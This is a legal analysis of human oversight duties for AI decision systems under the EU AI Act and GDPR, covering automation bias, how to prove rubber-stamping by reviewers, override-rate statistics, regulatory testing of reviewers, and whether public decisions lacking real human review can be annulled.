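Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing whether people are creditworthy, as in the loan applicant's case; deciding whether to end a working relationship, as in the courier's; and assessing the risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU. But a system that only applies rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so the Act does not help the traveller if Frontex is right that ETIAS uses no AI. It does not help the journalist either, because content moderation is not on the list. A second group of high-risk systems consists of AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

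A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it only checks work a human has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this exception because people may rely too much even on a system meant only to support them, and because no authority checks the provider's assessment in advance. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which covers credit scoring and probably the courier's fraud software.

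### What must the provider and the deployer do?

The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A delivery platform that writes and uses its own fraud-detection software is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

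- **Understand and monitor:** know what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions.
- **Stay aware of automation bias:** remember that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
- **Interpret:** read the output correctly, with the help of any available tools.
- **Override:** decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse its output.
- **Stop:** interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

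If a credit scoring program shows bank employees only the word "reject" and gives them no way to record a different result, they can neither interpret the output nor override it. The provider would probably be in breach even if the employees would have agreed with every rejection.

Article 26 binds deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when they are subject to a system listed in Annex III. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They can otherwise organise their staff as they like. The article does not mention time or workload, although an overseer with too many files arguably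 lacks the necessary "support".

The division is less clear when an organisation buys only a result. If a credit agency runs the software and sells the score, the agency is using the AI system, and the bank might argue that it is not a deployer and so has no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to human oversight. *SCHUFA* closed a similar gap in the GDPR, but no court has yet considered the problem under the AI Act.

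### Does a breach affect the individual decision?

Neither article requires anyone to look at a particular person's file. A bank might satisfy Article 26 by assigning oversight to a well-trained analyst who watches loan rejection rates on a dashboard and can switch the software off. But if nobody reads an applicant's file, the rejection could still breach the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions.

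Conversely, a bank can breach Article 26 and still properly refuse a particular loan. For example, a bank is in breach if it assigns oversight to a trainee who is not allowed to override anything. One application may nevertheless reach an experienced manager, who reads all of it and refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low.

EU data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could help ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. It can help if the overseer really considers individual cases. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR, because the test in *SCHUFA* covers the whole decision-making process. The AI Act addresses only how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its use.

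A breach of the AI Act may still be useful evidence. If nobody at the bank had the authority to override the software, the bank will struggle to show that a human had any real influence on the refusal. But the Act does not make the refusal void or require the bank to reconsider it.

### What makes oversight effective?

Article 14 requires oversight to be "effective" but doesn't define the term. In a 2026 commentary on the article, Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, organises the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises the commentary and a related podcast. In the podcast, Fink warned that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions without the understanding or time to influence them, which sets them up to fail.

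The official in the traveller's case may have had authority and comprehension, but also hundreds of other files waiting. The working environment is the hardest of the three to regulate through Article 14, because that article binds the provider, who does not control a border authority's staffing.

Fink also thinks that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of a system's output, but can give those affected a hearing. Article 14 of the AI Act relies heavily on such checks, whereas a person who contests a decision needs a hearing. This is a reason not to treat oversight under the AI Act as a substitute for the right to human intervention under the GDPR.

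### Why is the duty on automation bias hard to enforce?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. The Act expressly requires only the provider to enable overseers to be aware of this bias. But its causes include tiredness, workload and lack of training, which are largely under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26 to provide competent and trained overseers should also include making them aware of the bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

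Providers might also think they can meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because oversight has to be effective, so someone must check whether the warning works. They would even let automation bias count as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty. This may go too far, since a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it.

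Proving that automation bias occurred is difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one decision rarely shows why someone agreed with a system. Psychologists usually study the bias in experiments, but repeating an office's work under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable method for now. An expert could examine what the overseers were told about the bias, or check the timestamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

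It may also be unclear what an unbiased decision would have been. In one example, adapted from existing research, the provider of recruitment software states that the selection rate for minority groups should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An employer uses the software to invite three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer accepts the list. This might be automation bias or a reasonable judgement that a difference of one person is not unfair. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed statistical thresholds, so the provider's 80% figure does not determine whether the list is unfair.

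Because the Act mentions only excessive trust, it may also encourage providers to design systems that make overseers too sceptical. This would harm deployers and the people affected, for example when an employee wrongly overrides a recommendation to grant a loan.

These problems are most serious for someone trying to show that automation bias affected their own case. An authority inspecting the system has an easier task, because it can check whether the provider designed and tested measures against the bias without having to find a biased decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research, which would give inspectors something to compare those measures with.

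### When does the Act regulate a decision?

The Act comes closest to regulating individual decisions in its rules on remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

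Suppose a football club is legally allowed to compare faces at the stadium gate with a list of banned fans. If the system reports a match, two stewards must check it before the club turns the fan away. Under recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the log to record both checks. The log must identify both stewards, but they could still approve a match without properly checking it.

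Even this rule is formally part of the provider's design duty, because the provider's oversight measures must ensure the double check. If the club ignored those measures and let one steward decide, it would probably breach its own duty to follow the provider's instructions.

A broad exception lifts the requirement for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The requirement also has little relevance to visa applicants who give their fingerprints at a consulate, because they are actively involved in the identification. It may therefore protect the football fan better than many of the people whom the police or border authorities identify.

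Two other provisions restrict what the police may do with a match. Article 5 allows them to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person. It also forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone and is based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) contains the same ban for searches of recorded material, such as footage from a security camera. Police breach this ban if they arrest someone just because software matched the person's face to that footage, but probably not if a witness has also independently identified the person.

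These bans are stricter than the Law Enforcement Directive's general rule for the police, because national law cannot authorise exceptions. But neither provision states whether a decision that breaches the ban is invalid. By contrast, if a judge or other competent authority refuses to authorise a search that needs approval, the police must stop it immediately and delete the associated data. There is no similar requirement to release someone or reverse a decision based solely on a match.

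### What can an affected person do?

Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU rules. This is usually the financial supervisor for a bank's credit software, and normally a data protection authority for border and police systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the Office's complaint form and notes that complaints about other AI systems go to national authorities.

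The right to complain is weak. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work and follow their own procedures, but it does not entitle the person complaining to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can go to court if the data protection authority does not report on the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months. The Digital Omnibus on AI gives the AI Office four months to respond when a national authority asks it to act, but sets no such deadline for complaints from individuals.

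Article 86 is more useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies to most systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

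Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, so an organisation cannot refuse an explanation just because an employee signed the decision. Suppose a university uses AI to rank applicants and an admissions officer makes the final choice. A rejected applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but would have one under Article 86. If the officer simply followed the ranking, an honest explanation of the system's role would reveal that.

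The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. However, Article 86 does not entitle them to a human review or a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The courier would therefore rely mainly on platform work law, and the loan applicant on consumer credit law. Other laws can also restrict the right to an explanation, for example to protect a police investigation.

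The Act does not give affected people a right to compensation. They have to seek it under the GDPR, national law or, if the system was defective, product liability rules.

### What can the authorities do?

Under Article 79, if a market surveillance authority finds that a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, it can require the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the operator does not act in time, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. None of these measures reverses a refusal that the system has already helped to produce.

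artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the rules on fines in Article 99. A provider that breaches its design duties, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum. A small lender with a turnover of €20 million could therefore have to pay at most €600,000.

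When setting a fine, authorities consider how many people the breach affected and what the operator did to reduce the harm. A lender that discovers it had no competent overseers therefore has a reason to reopen old refusals, even though the Act does not require it to.

The prohibited practices in Article 5 carry a higher maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover. It is doubtful whether this maximum applies to a police decision based solely on a live match, because the rule on such decisions is a condition for using a permitted system. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a border authority or police force may face no fine in some countries.

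National law determines the penalty for refusing to give an explanation, because Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry the €15 million maximum fine. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, however, the AI Office can fine operators it supervises up to that maximum for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 86.

### When do the rules apply, and what did the 2026 amendment change?

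The oversight duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on adverse police decisions based solely on live biometric identification (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Complaints and explanations (Articles 85 and 86) | 2 August 2026 |
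| Oversight duties for systems on the Annex III list (Articles 14 and 26), including the ban for recorded material | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in the EU's large border and police databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date for the right to an explanation as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A person seeking an explanation could reply that the legislature postponed three specific parts of the Act, but not this right. Until a court decides,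 it is safer to request an explanation under other laws as well.

Older private systems may be exempt from the oversight duties for much longer. If a scoring system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same model. A bank could therefore use an unchanged system for years without having to assign an overseer under Article 26. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change.

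The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it affected oversight in three other ways:

- **Product safety:** the Commission can limit the provider's oversight duty for certain products if their own safety laws offer equivalent protection.
- **Machinery:** most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery. The Commission must add matching design requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, but the list of provisions it has to reflect does not include the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers.
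- **Training:** organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They must only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.

People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the training that Article 26 requires. The weaker training duty matters more for staff who work with other AI systems, such as the moderators who review the journalist's video.

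## How can anyone show that the human played no real part?

The authority's log records that an official handled the traveller's file, but not whether the official read it. The traveller cannot see how long the official had the file open, how many files were waiting or how often officials in that office reject a hit. The loan applicant and the courier may not even know whether an employee was involved.

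Seeing the whole file would not always help, because a careful reviewer who agrees with the system leaves the same log entry as a careless one. The best evidence is often about how an office handles all its cases, and the office holds most of that evidence.

### Which records could settle it?

| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and decision logs | Whether anyone opened the documents before signing | The organisation, sometimes its software supplier |
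| Time per case and daily workload | Whether the reviewer could have read the file | The organisation |
| Override rate for each reviewer | How often reviewers depart from the system | The organisation |
| Screens and manuals | Whether reviewers saw reasons and could record a different result | The organisation and the supplier |
| Job descriptions, instructions and targets | Whether reviewers could change the outcome without trouble | The organisation |
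| Training records | Whether reviewers knew how the system fails | The organisation |
| Written reasons | Whether the human added anything to the output | The organisation and the person affected |
| Refusals sent to other people | Whether the same text appears every time | Regulators, unions and lawyers |

Time per case is the hardest evidence to explain away. An official who handles 400 files in a seven-hour shift has an average of 63 seconds for each. That is too short to read a loan application with six months of bank statements, but it may be enough to check whether two dates of birth match, so a court also needs to know what the task was.

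Formal powers are weaker evidence of real human involvement. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, describes Polish job centres where advisers could override software that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In both cases, the job descriptions would have suggested that a human decided.

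Anyone can request some of these records under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their own data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but normally not the employees' names. If the log shows that nobody opened a loan application before it was rejected, that is almost enough on its own to prove that no human played a real part.

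Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a judgment of 19 March 2026 under which a controller may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation. An applicant who wants to know whether a person assessed the loan has a different purpose and would do well to state it.

### Who has to prove what?

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to comply with the data protection principles and to be able to show that it does, a duty known as accountability. Article 24 extends the duty to show compliance to the whole regulation. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency, the Court of Justice relied on accountability to hold that a controller facing a compensation claim must prove that its security measures were appropriate.

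The same reasoning should apply to human involvement. The loan applicant would have to show that the rejection significantly affected them and give some reason to think that software made the decision, such as a reply 20 seconds after the application. The bank would then have to prove that an employee really assessed the case or that an exception applied. The Court has not decided this point, but it would make little sense to expect the applicant to prove what the bank's employee did.

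The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023. Uber argued that its employees had decided to deactivate several drivers for fraud, but it did not explain what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. The court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

Regulators can also treat missing proof of human intervention as a problem in itself. A policy response by the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, describes concerns raised by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about software that selects people for checks. One concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan and included the condition that a selection may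 have significant consequences for someone only after such intervention.

The burden of proof decides who loses when evidence is missing, but not how much evidence is enough. A bank's training certificate and written procedure might persuade one national court, while another would dismiss them as paperwork. Accountability under the GDPR also does not govern every claim. If the traveller appeals against the refusal under administrative law, national rules of evidence apply, although the written justification that ETIAS officials must record would be an obvious document to request.

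Complaining to a data protection authority may be the cheapest way to get the most useful figures. Article 58 lets the authority demand all the information it needs from a controller, including override rates for a whole office, which people would not normally get by requesting their own data.

### What must an explanation contain?

An explanation of the system's result can help show how much the human added. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

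The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved, and in 2019 a court found that it had failed to do so. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce that ruling, even though the company had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged the refusal, and the court hearing her challenge appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of the scores the company had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

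The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

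An explanation of what would have changed the outcome can reveal that the human only approved the system's decision. If a bank can state that another €300 of monthly income would have led to acceptance, it is hard to see what the employee who signed the rejection contributed.

A company cannot refuse to explain just because it has trade secrets or holds other people's data. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Secrecy should justify withholding staff training records or the time spent on a file even less, since these reveal little about how an algorithm works.

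The judgment has a serious limit for anyone trying to prove rubber-stamping, because it concerns solely automated decisions under Article 22. A bank can reply that an employee made the decision and that it owes no such explanation. The applicant would then have to prove that the decision was automated before getting the evidence needed to prove it. A complaint to the regulator avoids this problem, as do the newer rights to an explanation in consumer credit and platform work, which also apply when software only supported a decision.

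### Do reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

Legislatures long assumed that they do. In 2021 the American researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were mostly unable to perform the role the policies gave them. Green also warned that such policies could make flawed systems look legitimate. The EDPS made a similar case in 2025 with a list of 12 mistaken assumptions:

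- **About the technology:** systems operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and they hand over to a person in unusual cases.
- **About people working with systems:** automation does not influence human judgement; no decision is automated if a human supervises; operators have the authority to decide; humans and machines work better together; operators have the means to override; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
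- **About people:** operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

The experimental evidence supports much of this criticism, but it does not show that people simply obey machines. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest studies, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. But the system was simulated, so the figures cannot predict error rates in a hospital.

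*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a recruitment experiment in which 528 people in the United States completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White candidates and two from another racial group were similarly qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. In some conditions, even participants who considered the recommendations poor shifted towards them. But the participants were not professional recruiters, and because the main candidates were equally good, they could follow the AI without choosing anyone worse.

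For an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with one that used both. Participants knew which kind of AI they had. They often ignored its advice, choosing the applicant it favoured only about 55% of the time even when its grades clearly differed. Yet they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Choices made without AI slightly favoured women, but those made with the discriminatory AI disadvantaged them. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that the review is good, because people may override the wrong cases.

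How well reviewers correct an AI's error can also depend on whether the error is too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts (working teachers in Greece, according to PsyPost) student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as an AI's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Reviewers may therefore be worst at correcting AI decisions that are too harsh, which are the ones people complain about.

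Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. According to an audit cited by the EDPS, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. But staff at an American child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, also reports studies in which judges frequently overrode recommendations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying so heavily on artificial checking tasks.

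These results undermine the assumption that a signature normally implies an independent check, although no experiment can prove that a particular official failed to read a particular file. A court that accepts the results has good reason to ask for evidence of review beyond the signature.

### What does a 1% override rate prove?

Suppose a bank's software recommends a result on each of 10,000 loan applications, and employees change 100 of them. The applicant's lawyer argues that a 1% override rate proves rubber-stamping. The bank answers that its software is rarely wrong. Both explanations fit the figure, and so does one that is worse for the bank:

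| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Correct results changed by mistake | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful review | 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Poor software, almost no review | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Poor software, changes at random | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 2,060 |

The override rate depends on three unknown quantities: how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers catch, and what share of its correct results they wrongly change. A rate of about 1% could mean that reviewers catch 83% of the errors made by software that is wrong in 1.2% of cases, or only 5% of the errors made by software that is wrong in 20% of cases. It might also occur if a manager told staff to change one case in every hundred so that the statistics looked better.

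To tell which explanation is right, the bank could slip 100 files with known errors into the employees' normal work. Careful reviewers would catch about 83 and the rubber-stampers about five. Chance could not explain such a gap, because a result of five is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 2% to 11%, and a result of 83 with roughly 74% to 90%. The test should also include files in which the software is right, since an employee who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors.

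The bank could also have experts thoroughly reassess 300 of the 9,900 decisions that nobody changed. In the first situation they would probably find one error or none, and in the second about 58. This would measure the software's accuracy on real applications, whereas planted files only test the reviewers.

A reviewer who detects few errors can still be meaningfully involved in the decision. The radiologists, for example, presumably looked at the mammograms before they accepted a wrong suggestion. Missing most of the planted errors is strong evidence of rubber-stamping when the errors are obvious, such as another person's name on the bank statements, but much weaker evidence when they are subtle.

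### How could regulators test human review?

Baggage screening already uses tests of this kind. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine and immediately shows them whether they noticed. For decisions about people, the planted cases would have to be fictitious, or someone would have to remove them before they took effect.

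The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system. Auditors could compare the usual procedure with one in which reviewers record their own view before they see the output. If reviewers disagree with the software far more often when they record their own view first, the usual procedure is probably influencing their decisions. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated. The paper offers this as advice on organising oversight and disclaims any legal interpretation, but a similar presumption in court would help people who cannot see the records.

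In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests as ways to assess whether human oversight is effective, as the AI Act requires. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that staff attended training and that a stop button exists, but cannot tell whether anyone detects errors. An empirical test can measure this, but it needs specialists, may have to be repeated when the software or staff change, and may not apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight.

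More detailed checklists would at least improve the records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes asking how the system logs overrides and whether reviewers can adjust results outside predefined exceptional cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses an example in which AI assesses job applicants. It separates the people who watch individual cases from those who look for patterns across groups, and sets out when each must report to the other. An applicant who could obtain these reports would learn much more from them than from a log of clicks.

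Every test also needs cases with a known right answer, and some decisions have none. For example, nobody may ever find out whether a refused traveller would have overstayed. A tester can still plant a narrower error, such as a hit triggered by a conviction when the file contains a court document clearing the traveller of it. An official who reads the file should notice that document.

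## Is a public authority's decision invalid if the required human was missing?

A public decision made without the required human intervention is usually open to challenge, but it is rarely void from the start. It remains in effect until a court annuls it, and the person affected normally has to go to court within a short deadline. The GDPR and the laws on borders and policing do not specify whether the court must annul the decision. That depends on general administrative law, under which only some procedural defects lead to annulment.

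### When do the EU courts annul a decision?

The EU courts can annul decisions of the EU's own bodies. Suppose an EU agency uses software alone to reject a researcher's grant application. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the researcher has two months to bring an action. The researcher can argue that the agency lacked competence, infringed an essential procedural requirement, infringed the Treaties or another rule of EU law, or misused its powers. If the action succeeds, the court declares the decision void and the agency must reconsider the application.

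A decision counts as valid until it is annulled or withdrawn, even if it has serious defects. In 1992 the EU's lower court held that a Commission decision fining plastics manufacturers was so defective that it had never existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed on appeal in 1994 and annulled the decision instead. The CJEU treats a decision as non-existent only if its defects are both extremely serious and obvious, and the absence of a required human is rarely obvious from the decision itself.

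An EU body's decision can be annulled for breaching an essential procedural requirement even if the body would have reached the same result without the breach. In *Case C-286/95 P* (2000), the CJEU upheld the annulment of a fine of ECU 10 million that the Commission had imposed on the chemicals company ICI. The Commission's own rules required its President and Executive Secretary to sign the adopted text, so that everyone could be certain what it contained. They signed only after the Commission had sent ICI the decision and ICI had gone to court. The late signatures did not repair the decision, and ICI did not have to prove that the text was wrong or that the missing signatures had harmed it. The EU courts must raise this kind of defect themselves if they find it.

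A French exporter of frozen chickens won on similar grounds in the CJEU's *Tilly-Sabco SAS v European Commission* (2017). National representatives were entitled to see a draft regulation on export subsidies 14 days before their committee met. The Commission showed it to them only at the meeting, as a photocopy of the previous regulation with the old amounts crossed out in pencil, and completed the formalities the same afternoon. It argued that ten more days would have changed nothing. The Court annulled the regulation anyway, but kept it in effect until the Commission replaced it, because the case had revealed no error in the regulation's content.

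With other defects, the outcome does matter. If an EU body fails to hear someone before it decides, the EU courts annul the decision only if the result might otherwise have been different. The two groups of defects can be hard to separate. In 2013 the General Court annulled the approval of a genetically modified potato because the Commission had not shown two advisory committees the latest scientific opinion. It added that the result could have been substantially different if the Commission had followed the rules.

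An agency's internal rules can also bind it. *Staff Matters* (2026), Union Syndicale's newsletter on EU staff law, reports a case about a senior appointment in which an institution had broken its own procedural rules. The court annulled the act because this breached essential procedural requirements. If the grant agency's own rules required an employee to check every automated rejection, the researcher could rely on them.

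### Three readings of the human requirement

A court could classify a required human in three ways:

- **A condition of the power to decide:** only a human may take the decision, so a decision without one is always invalid.
- **An essential safeguard:** the authority has the power to decide, but a court annuls the decision without asking whether a human would have changed it.
- **An ordinary procedural step:** a court annuls the decision only if the result might have been different.

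The wording of each law gives some guidance. The ETIAS Regulation forbids National Units from deciding automatically on the basis of a screening rule, which suggests that software has no power to refuse anyone on that ground. After *SCHUFA*, the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions supports a similar argument. A right to ask for human intervention afterwards can hardly be a condition of the power to decide, because it applies only once the authority has decided. The AI Act's oversight duties are even less closely tied to individual decisions, so breaching them might not even count as a defect in the decision-making procedure.

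Rubber-stamping is difficult to fit into the first reading. The official who confirmed the traveller's hit without opening the file was human, had the power to refuse and formally used it. A court that only looked for a signature, as in the ICI case, would annul an unsigned refusal but uphold this one. But the signatures on the ICI decision served to fix its text, which did not depend on how carefully the signatories had considered it. The human check in ETIAS is there so that someone assesses the traveller's case, and a court should therefore ask whether anyone did.

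### What do the rulings on comparable defects suggest?

The Court of Justice's best-known ruling on the consequences of a national authority's procedural defect is *M. G., N. R. v Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2013). It concerned two men whom the Netherlands was detaining to remove them from the country. In April 2013 the Dutch authorities extended their detention by up to 12 months without properly hearing them. A district court accepted that this infringed the men's rights but left the extensions in place. Under Dutch law, annulling the extensions would have required the men's immediate release, and the authorities could not have adopted a corrected decision.

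EU law did not specify the consequences of failing to hear the men, so the Court applied the principle of national procedural autonomy. National law determined the consequences, within the limits of equivalence and effectiveness. But the Court also held that a national court may end the detention only if the breach actually deprived the person of the chance to argue their case better, to the extent that the outcome could have been different. In the Court's view, releasing people automatically when the conditions for detention were met would undermine the directive on returning people who are staying illegally.

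In *Consequences of the Violation by Administrative Authorities of the Right to be heard*, Duijkersloot concludes that the Court left room for national law but essentially set an EU framework, and considers the result balanced. Basilien-Gainche (2014) is much more critical, arguing that the ruling deprives the right to be heard of its substance.

*M.G. and N.R.* is the best authority for treating the absence of a required human as an ordinary procedural defect, but the analogy with the right to be heard is imperfect. If an authority fails to hear someone, a court can ask what that person would have said and whether it could have mattered, but if nobody assessed the case, the court has to imagine how an official would have weighed the facts, which is the work the authority failed to do. The test is also easier to meet than it may seem, because it requires only that the outcome *could* have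 been different.

The outcome can depend on who has to prove whether a defect affected the decision. In the CJEU's *Gemeinde Altrip, Gebrüder Hört GbR, Willi Schneider v Land Rheinland-Pfalz* (2013), a German municipality and others challenged a flood retention scheme because they considered its environmental assessment inadequate. German courts generally expected challengers to prove that the decision might have been different without the defect. The CJEU allowed national law to disregard a defect that made no difference to the decision. But the national court must reach that conclusion from the authority's or developer's evidence and the case file, without putting any of the burden of proof on the applicant. It must also consider how serious the defect was and whether it deprived the public of a guarantee meant to let them participate.

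Two years later, the CJEU's *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2015) applied this to Germany's general rule on harmless procedural errors. The Court held that refusing annulment only because applicants could not prove that a defect had affected the decision made their EU right "totally ineffective". But it allowed Germany to require that the defect infringe a right of the applicant. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice ensures standing for individuals to challenge breaches* describes a similar later ruling, which lets member states limit individuals' challenges to defects that deprived them of their own right to participate. That limit would not prevent the traveller's challenge, because the missing assessment was of the traveller's own file.

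These environmental rulings rest on directives that provide for wide access to justice, so they do not directly apply to a refused travel authorisation. But the Court was concerned that applicants could not prove the effect of defects in complex and technical procedures, and that concern is at least as strong when the authority holds the logs and the software.

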